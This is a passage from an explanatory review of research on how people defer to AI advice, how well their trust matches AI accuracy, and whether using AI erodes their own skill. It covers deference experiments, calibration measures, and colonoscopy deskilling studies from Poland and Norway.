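| Experiment | Adviser | Told the right answer after each discussion? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
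|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. Unsure people may change their answer for no particular reason, and Jones and colleagues estimated from the confidence ratings in the first experiment that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people who had learned of each error. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference.

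The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the chatbot. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The switching rate is therefore 100% minus relative self-reliance. About 3% would have switched by chance. Among participants who got no feedback, 48% switched from their correct answer when the chatbot had been wrong every time, and 38% did when it had been right every time, but this difference is not reliable.

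Feedback allowed people to adjust. They mostly started out willing to be persuaded and became less so when they learned of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, chatbots won 83% of disagreements in the first discussion, and a perfect record raised that share only a little.

That experiment also paired some of its participants, US adults recruited online, with human advisers. Across all discussions, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. This doesn't show that people prefer AI to experts, because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge. They also had to argue against their own first answer 48% of the time, and the chatbot's messages were about four times as long as theirs. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with a chatbot guessed correctly. The difference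 therefore reflects the chatbot's better arguments as well as any preference for AI.

Across the experiments, people who were 50% confident were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confidently right resisted changing their answers. However, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence also kept some people from correcting their mistakes.

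People's opinions of the adviser were a poor guide to whether they followed its advice. Participants in the first experiment rated the consistently wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still took its final piece of advice. But they earned nothing for correct answers, and all five discussions took place in one session. The chatbot was also trying to persuade them in a way that an AI system making an honest mistake is not.

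### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot while solving seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A version of ChatGPT appeared alongside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

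In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 could use it. Those who could use it opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles.

| | Share of puzzles solved | Followed the chatbot after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | |
| Chatbot gives right answers | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 31.5% | 79.8% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

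The 79.8% following rate does not measure how often the chatbot changed people's answers, because the experiment did not ask for an answer before giving the advice. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, so many who followed it would have given it without help. A comparison with the group that had no chatbot gives a rough estimate of the effect. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but people opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the advice had an effect only when people opened the chatbot, it lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the following rate suggests.

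"Surrender" also describes a state of mind that the answers can't establish, because someone who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it without thinking. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed the wrong advice less often, and people who said they trusted AI followed it more often, which gives some indirect support to the idea of surrender.

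The second experiment, with 485 people, tested a 30-second limit for each puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy but barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious of all advice.

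Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so they can't tell which one worked. Jones and colleagues varied feedback alone, and their results suggest that it caused at least part of the effect. In both sets of experiments, many people kept accepting wrong answers even after learning of earlier errors.

### From the laboratory to work

No study seems to have tested directly whether these results predict behaviour at work by measuring the same people in both settings. Such a study could give 200 radiologists a deference test, then compare their scores with how often they accepted the AI's mistakes in their hospitals over the following year. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the puzzles "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use.

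There are good reasons to doubt that the percentages carry over to professional work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and 7 only simulated the AI. A student who gives up her own answer to a physics question loses nothing. A radiologist's training, reputation and concern for her patient might make her more careful, but a queue of scans and perhaps years of seeing the software be right might make her more likely to defer.

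The order of events also differs, because at work the advice is often on the screen before the person has formed a view. A programmer sees suggested code while typing, and someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter may never have written a draft of their own. Asking people to commit to an answer first may change how they treat the advice, so the standard procedure may alter the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

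The evidence is mixed on whether people use AI advice better when they give their own answer first. Fogliato and colleagues had some participants predict whether a defendant would be arrested again before they saw the AI's prediction, while others saw it together with the question. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo and colleagues question that conclusion because the best achievable score differed between the two groups. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians did best when the AI's advice arrived after a first diagnosis and worst with no AI at all. If that holds more widely, laboratory tests that require a first answer will overstate how well people handle advice at work.

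Asking workers how much they rely on AI is not a good substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore explained about 18% of the variance in behaviour, even though both measurements came from the same experiment.

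The effect of feedback may carry over from the laboratory to everyday life better than the percentages do. A programmer whose code fails a test finds out within seconds that the AI was wrong. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and someone who took a chatbot's advice about a quarrel may never find out. If the laboratory results apply, people are likely to keep accepting bad advice longest where they learn of errors late or not at all. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing occupations, without assuming that 48% of people at work would give up a correct answer.

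### A deference test that researchers can repeat

A repeatable test needs advice that the researchers have deliberately made wrong, because a very accurate current AI might make only two errors in 100 questions, too few to show whether people notice them. Researchers should tell participants afterwards which answers were false.

The number of useful cases can still be small. If a participant is right on half of 20 questions and the advice is independently right on half, only about 5 questions will combine a right first answer with wrong advice, so one changed answer moves relative self-reliance by 20 percentage points. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the adviser's position after the participant had answered. A test could do the same by storing two pieces of advice for each question, one for each option. The adviser should still agree with participants sometimes, or they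 will notice that it always contradicts them.

Choosing between stored text and a live chatbot is harder. Live chatbots don't always follow instructions. On one question about sourdough, the chatbots that Jones and colleagues had told to defend the wrong answer stopped defending it 54% of the time. OpenAI had also withdrawn the first model, GPT-4.5, before the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 instead. Stored advice avoids both problems and allows a frozen advice set, in which the questions and the AI's answers stay the same in every wave. But conversation is more persuasive. In the third experiment, participants sided with chatbots in 42% of the final disagreements and with one-line hints in 17%. A reasonable compromise is to use stored advice with a full written argument for the main test and let a smaller group talk to a current chatbot.

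Participants should rate their confidence in their answer before and after seeing the advice. Giving up an answer held with 20% confidence is quite different from giving up one held with 95%. If those tested in 2030 switch answers more often than those tested in 2027, researchers can use the ratings to tell whether participants had become less sure of themselves or more willing to abandon answers they were sure of. Separately, participants should say before the test how often they expect the AI to be right.

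The test also needs a human adviser, because people might become more willing to take advice from anyone. Suppose the share who switch to an AI's answer rises from 50% to 65% over five years. If the share who switch to a human's answer rises from 45% to 60%, little of the change is specific to AI. The comparison can also shift quickly. In Fu and Hanaki's later experiment, students relied on linguistic experts more than another group relied on ChatGPT, but less than a group in an earlier experiment had relied on ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI may have changed between the experiments.

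For a fair comparison, the human and the AI should give the same advice in the same words. Researchers could arrange this without deceiving anyone by using answers that both an expert and an AI system had endorsed, including some wrong ones. They would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups.

| Group | What participants do | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | Answer, see the AI's advice, answer again | Measures deference to AI |
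| Human adviser | Answer, see the same advice from a human expert, answer again | Shows whether a change is specific to AI |
| Advice first | See the question and the AI's advice together, answer once | Comes closer to how people meet advice at work |
| No advice | Answer once, alone | Shows how many people would have given the AI's answer anyway |

None of the groups should learn the right answers until the end, since even four rounds of feedback can change how people treat an adviser. The researchers should keep every first answer, confidence rating, piece of advice and final answer, not only the scores, so that anyone can later calculate a different measure of deference for the earlier waves.

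## Whether trust matches AI accuracy

In the deference test, participants say beforehand how often they expect the AI to be right. Answers to the more familiar question, "How much do you trust AI?", make a poor baseline because the question doesn't specify a system, a task or the stakes. One person may think of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car, and someone who lets a chatbot correct commas may not let it check a drug dose. What people picture also changes over time. Someone who answers 6 out of 10 in 2027 with a chatbot in mind, and 6 again in 2030 with an agent that books flights in mind, has in effect answered two different questions.

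Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and staff at a German university campus to rate AI's reliability from 1 to 8, three times in about six months. The average rating was 4.1, then 5.0, then 4.9. Meanwhile, the share using the AI search tool Perplexity rose from 10% to 30%, and the share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Ratings may have risen because respondents became more trusting, because the tools improved, or because people were rating different products.

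The Trust in Automation questionnaire, published by Moritz Körber in 2018, asks how far people agree with statements about a particular system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju used two such statements about the assistant that would help with a particular task. They also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to answer the next question correctly. Only this second rating can be checked against the assistant's accuracy, because a trust rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of correct answers.

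A survey can get a similar number by showing people ten tasks and asking how many a named system will get right.

| Question | What it names | What a higher answer next year could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "How much do you trust AI?" | Nothing | More trust, better AI, or a new idea of what AI is |
| "I can rely on this system for this task" (1 to 5) | System and task | More trust, a better system, or a looser standard for a 4 |
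| "How many of these ten tasks will it get right?" | System and exact tasks | A higher expectation, which researchers can check |

A short trust scale is still worth keeping, because it may measure a willingness to rely on the system that a forecast misses. Someone may expect a chatbot to be right 95% of the time about both recipes and drug doses, but rely on it only for recipes. Forecasts also vary with people's general trust in automation. Biswas and colleagues found that, before participants had seen the assistant do anything, each extra point on a 5-point scale of this trust was associated with a forecast about 8 points higher.

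### The calibration gap

The calibration gap measures how far a person overestimates or underestimates a system:

calibration gap = expected accuracy − actual accuracy

In 2027, Nadia expects a chatbot to answer 90% of a set of medical questions correctly, and it gets 70% right. The gap between her expectation and its accuracy is +20 points. A year later she still expects 90%, but a new version gets 92% right, so her gap is −2 points. Her gap shrank only because the chatbot improved, but someone who saw just the two gaps would think she had learned to judge AI very well.

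Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting expected and actual accuracy separately. Nadia's expectation didn't change, so the whole change in her gap came from the 22-point change in the chatbot's accuracy. As AI improves, the gap could change for a whole population even if people's expectations stay the same. The improvement can also make careful people look worse. Someone who correctly expected 70% accuracy in 2027 and hasn't used the chatbot since would now underestimate it by 22 points.

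The average gap between expected and actual accuracy can hide large errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If half of a group expects 50% accuracy from a system that is 70% accurate, and the other half expects 90%, the average gap is zero even though everyone is wrong by 20 points. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, participants who received extra information expected an accuracy of 68.2% on average, and the others expected 67.0%. But the first group's individual estimates missed the true rate by 13.8 points on average, compared with 18.4 for the second. The better estimates made little difference to how participants used the recommendations.

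Researchers who compare published figures for the "calibration gap" should also check how each paper defines the term. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses it for a comparison between people's confidence in an AI's answers and the AI's own confidence.

### Knowing which answers will be wrong

Henrique and Santos (2025) set a stricter standard in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*. They say a person with perfectly calibrated trust can tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Measuring that requires the person to make a forecast for each task, such as "I'm 80% sure it will get this one right."

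The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the AI is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong.

The table shows four invented people who make forecasts about an AI's answers to the same ten questions, seven of which it gets right. The last column gives the percentage of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the person thought the right one was more likely to be correct, with ties counted as half. Statisticians call this measure the AUC, and guessing gives 50%.

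| Person | Forecasts | Calibration gap | Brier score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70% for every question | 0 | 0.21 | 50% |
| Omar | 90% for the seven right answers, 20% for the three wrong ones | −1 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Lena | 90% for every question | +20 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Paul | 100% for the three wrong answers and four right ones, 0% for the other three | 0 | 0.60 | 29% |

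Ines and Paul both have a gap of zero, but Ines can't tell which answers will be wrong, and Paul is sure that all three wrong answers are right. Only Omar would know when to double-check.

The Brier score doesn't fully solve the problem with Nadia. If she gives every question 90% in both years, her score improves from 0.25 to 0.074 only because the chatbot makes fewer mistakes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* warns that a constant forecast can score well when one outcome is much more common than the other. A fair comparison is someone who always forecasts the chatbot's true accuracy, as Ines does, and would score 0.21 in the first year and 0.074 in the second. Nadia didn't beat that score in either year. Her share of correctly ranked pairs stays at 50% in both years, which shows that she never knew which answers would be wrong.

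People can also become better calibrated without getting better at telling cases apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) trained people to recognise blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, with the help of AI predictions. The group that saw the AI's original, poorly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated themselves, but gained little or no advantage over the others in distinguishing the cells. AI systems also have difficulty telling their own correct answers from incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which a measure of AI models' uncertainty correctly ranked 79% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, on average. This figure gives a rough idea of how well people might do at the same task.

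Henrique and Santos propose a different measure, the reward a team loses by following the wrong opinions. Like the losses that Guo and colleagues calculate, it is useful for judging decisions, but it doesn't separate what people expect of the AI from what they do. Someone who suspects that the AI is wrong but follows it anyway gets the same score as someone who suspects nothing.

### Whether experience improves calibration

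People can learn when an AI is likely to be wrong if they find out after each answer whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was, 50 times in a row. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue to whether the AI was right.

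One group of participants had an overconfident AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. For another group, the AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high. This group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members scored 60% or less in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

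This experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the stated confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a rash may get no confidence figure and no feedback.

Biswas and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which the same assistant was good at some tasks and bad at others. They gave 240 US adults ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. A script made the simulated assistant right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on picture questions. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and said how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

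Participants' expectations moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the new evidence justified under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone expects 70% accuracy and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen seven right answers out of ten. One wrong answer makes it seven out of eleven, so their expectation should fall to about 64%. A typical participant would have lowered it only to about 67%. The researchers had estimated how firmly people held their views by asking what they would expect after one right or one wrong answer, so participants moved less than their own earlier answers implied. The strictest quality checks left only about half of the data, but looser checks gave nearly the same result.

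Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. A person whose expectation was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Part of the reason may be that some people are optimistic about every task. When the analysis compared each person only with themselves, the link almost disappeared, although two changes of task per person are too few for a strong test. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. By the study's estimate, people who had just seen the assistant score 90% began the next task with expectations about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it score 30%.

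*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* treats any such carry-over of expectations between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since an assistant that does one thing well may also be good at others. But a baseline should measure expectations for each kind of task separately, because experience with one can mislead people about another. These expectations also matter for behaviour, since the odds that a participant would let the assistant answer were roughly twice as high at an expected accuracy of 90% as at 50%.

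People learn less from experience about an adviser's accuracy when nobody tells them the right answers. After their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate how often the adviser had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants who had received feedback gave average ratings of 3.0 for the adviser that had been right in all of the first four discussions, 4.6 for the one that had been right in half of them and 5.6 for the one that had been right in none. Without feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so participants distinguished the first adviser from the other two but didn't distinguish those two from each other.

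Trust ratings can rise or fall with experience, and neither change shows that people are learning. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent over successive sessions, whichever version they used. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people who wrote with AI and found that trust rose by about 0.11 points on a 7-point scale with each exchange. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), trust fell over 15 examples. That study also tried to estimate how well trust matched the system's trustworthiness as the task went on, but the estimates were unreliable.

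The three-wave study by Hümmer and colleagues spanned months. In every wave, participants attempted the same four maths problems, with ChatGPT if they wished, and said whether they thought their solutions were correct. For the hardest problem, they had to maximise a profit under several constraints.

| Hardest problem | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the wave | 21 | 36 | 23 |
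| Asked ChatGPT | 41.2% | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| Thought their solution was correct | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Solutions that were correct | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Difference | +13.6 points | +34.6 points | +46.0 points |

(One table in the paper gives the last difference as 80.8 points, but the paper's own counts of correct answers give 46.0.)

The evidence that people became much more overconfident as they used AI more is weak. On the second-hardest problem, the difference between belief and accuracy shrank from 27.9 to 21.5 points. On the hardest problem, the belief percentages imply that only 11 people answered the belief question in the first wave and 16 in the last, while the accuracy figures cover 20 and 23 people. A yes-or-no question also exaggerates overconfidence. If everyone is 60% sure that a solution is correct, and 60% of the solutions are, everyone may still answer yes, which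 would make the difference 40 points.

The study was designed as a panel, but some people dropped out, and at least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new. The share of students also rose from 43% in the first wave to 61% in the second. The analysis compared whole waves without statistical tests, and there was no group without AI. The study therefore can't show that experience made anyone's calibration better or worse.

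It also measured people's confidence in their own solutions, not how accurate they expected ChatGPT to be. Another question came closer by asking how many of the AI's results were correct. For simple problems, the share who answered "all" rose from 22% to 48%. But Hümmer and colleagues scored only the participants' solutions, not ChatGPT's, so we can't tell whether the rise was justified.

### What researchers need to store

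To calculate calibration later, researchers need four linked records for every forecast.

| Record | What it should contain | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The forecast for each task, made before the person sees the AI's answer, and the exact wording of the question | Only an overall impression remains, or a forecast influenced by the answer |
| Task | The full text and any images | Easier tasks can look like better AI |
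| AI system | Version, settings, standing instructions and tools such as web search | The expectation and the accuracy may belong to different systems |
| Scored answer | The AI's full answer, its mark and the marking rules | Nobody can check a disputed mark |

For the third record, Jones and colleagues reported the exact version of GPT-4.5 they used in their first experiment, the instructions they gave it, and the setting that controls how much its answers vary.

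A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Researchers should therefore score each forecast against one stored answer, and also run every question perhaps 20 times to estimate the chatbot's usual accuracy.

A survey also needs two sets of questions, a random set for measuring the calibration gap and a set with many wrong AI answers for measuring the share of pairs ranked correctly. The second set is needed because, as in the deference test, a very accurate system makes too few mistakes on ordinary questions. Adding questions that the system gets wrong would distort the calibration gap, since someone who correctly expects 95% accuracy on ordinary questions would look badly overconfident on a set where the system scores 50%, but the share of pairs ranked correctly doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong.

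## Skill without AI

A doctor who suspects that software has misread a scan still has to be able to read the scan herself. In principle, researchers can test this ability just by taking the AI away and counting correct answers, but explaining a low score is harder.

### Three reasons for a low score

Someone who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may be trying less hard now that the help is gone. Suppose three radiologists start using AI in 2027. Each reads 100 X-rays without it just before starting, and two more equally difficult sets of 100 in 2030.

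| | Right in 2027 | Right in 2030 | Right in 2030 with a bonus for accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 80 | 65 | 66 | Lost the skill |
| Karim | 63 | 65 | 65 | Never acquired it |
| Jun | 80 | 65 | 79 | Tried less hard |

All three score 65 on the ordinary 2030 test. The 2027 score distinguishes Karim from the other two, and the bonus distinguishes Jun from Rosa. But the table doesn't show whether AI slowed Karim's learning. If similar radiologists who trained without AI went from 63 to 78 over the same years, he probably missed about 13 points of learning. If they also ended at 65, AI probably didn't slow him down. Rosa's loss needs the same comparison, because she may have moved to a job with fewer X-rays.

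To tell these explanations apart, a study needs an unaided test before people start using AI, a matching test later, and a comparison group that uses AI less. It should also offer a randomly chosen half of the people in the later test a reward for accuracy. Time spent and questions skipped are easy to record and are also signs of effort. For the general public, national skill tests may supply some of the earlier scores.

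A refresher course could provide further evidence, because Rosa would probably get back to 80 faster than Karim would reach it for the first time. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest to treat of the harms it discusses, at least in principle, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced.

### Fewer adenomas in Poland

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, partly because clinics already count what their doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

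*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the detection rate at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

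The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so they had already acquired the skill. Three months seems a short time to lose it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, so the fall would be partly due to reduced effort.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed capacity at the centres, which took more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but researchers can't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was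 unknown for more than a third of the patients.

In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI (186 of 734), which is also below the original 28.4%. If the software helps, as many randomised trials have found, this rate should have been above 28.4% unless the patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists had become worse even with help. This is weak evidence for either explanation, since the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

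About two thirds of the fall also came from the 5 women among the endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Anything else that changed for the women in the same months, such as the patients they saw, could have had a large effect on the result.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that two other measures did not decline significantly and describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That objection is weak for one of the measures, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about as steep a drop as in the detection rate, and the confidence interval for the change only just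 included zero.

The other measure counts advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer. Endoscopists found 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after. If they did get worse, they may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. But they found only about 90 advanced adenomas in the whole comparison, too few to rule out a substantial decline in detecting those as well.

### No clear change in Norway

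*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth in the bowel, which may or may not be an adenoma).

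| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

An odds ratio below 1 means endoscopists found polyps less often after using AI than before. All three intervals include 1, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed no deskilling. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why only one found a decline.

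| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size, or a cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye |
| When endoscopists worked without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | After they had stopped using AI |
| Endoscopists | 19, all very experienced | 13, of whom 7 were less experienced |
| Duration | 6 months | More than 3 years |
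| Known changes in patients | Younger, more often male, more from waiting lists | For less experienced endoscopists, older and with less bowel disease |
| Comparison group that never used AI | None | None |

If AI makes endoscopists less alert to tiny growths, the Polish measure could show that effect but the Norwegian one would not. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

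The difference in exposure may matter more. An endoscopist used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may search less actively on a day without boxes, and recover the habit once the software is gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could be temporary in this way. Patients examined on days without AI would still be worse off, but the endoscopists would not have lost the skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

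Changes in the patients could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists. The median age of their patients rose from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. In this study, endoscopists found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so both changes would have raised the detection rate. The odds ratios in the table adjust for differences between endoscopists but not for differences between patients.

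These doctors were also still learning. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and without AI they might have improved a good deal in that time. A flat result could mean that, like Karim, they missed some learning. Showing this would require a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI.

The two studies could both be right, because a real decline of 3 percentage points falls within both confidence intervals. The experienced Norwegians started with a detection rate of 28.3%, and the interval from 0.76 to 1.12 corresponds to a later rate between about 23% and 31%. The Norwegian data therefore fit a small improvement, but also a fall of 5 points, nearly as large as the 6-point fall in Poland. The Polish data also fit a fall of less than 2 points.

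The gap between the two results could be due to chance. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians. If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. So the Norwegian study is some evidence against a large lasting loss, but it doesn't refute the Polish one.

Neither study can show which doctors lost skill. Three of the experienced Norwegians had a higher detection rate in the last phase than in the first, and three had a lower one. The busiest of those whose rate fell by more than 5 points went from 78 detections in 216 colonoscopies (36%) to 74 in 260 (28%), and even that drop could be due to chance.

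Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years leaves plenty of time for ordinary learning to offset a loss of skill. In a reply to letters about their own study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a way of generating hypotheses and called for better trials.

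### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, since everyone gets the same questions and chance decides who has AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, which recruited 1,222 people in the United States and analysed the results of 1,058. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had the problem and could give the answer immediately. Others did the same problems alone. After roughly ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI and everyone did three more problems without help. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

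| Experiment | Group | Solved | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | Had AI earlier | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 1. Fractions | Never had AI | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | Had AI earlier | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | Never had AI | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | Had AI earlier | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | Never had AI | 89% | 10% | 1% |

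The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that minimum by copying its answers. As a result, the analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other, so it probably removed more of the weak participants from the group without AI. The second experiment fixed this by excluding people based on a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

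The gap is unlikely to be a loss of skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the AI group's missed practice.

Effort probably explains much of the rest. In each experiment, about half of the gap in problems solved comes from skipped problems and half from wrong answers. This split is only a rough guide to the role of effort, because someone may skip a problem they couldn't have solved, or get one wrong by rushing. Paying a random half of each group for correct answers would have given a better estimate. If the gap had nearly vanished among the people paid, that would have shown that the AI group could still do the problems and had mostly stopped trying.

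In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The 37 people in the last group had worked alone, like the comparison group, which solved only 77%. Luck may explain part of that gap because the group was so small, but its members were probably also better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their higher score doesn't show that asking for hints protects skill.

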